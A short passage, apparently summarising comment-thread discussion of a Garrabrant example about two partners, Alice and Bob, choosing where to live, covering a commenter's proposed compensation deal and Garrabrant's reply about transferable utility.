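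The same commenter says that Alice and Bob have missed a better deal. They could agree that if the offer falls through, they will move to Boston and Bob will more than compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that if Alice and Bob could transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. Garrabrant made the example about where to spend the rest of their lives because he wanted a decision too big for one partner to compensate the other.
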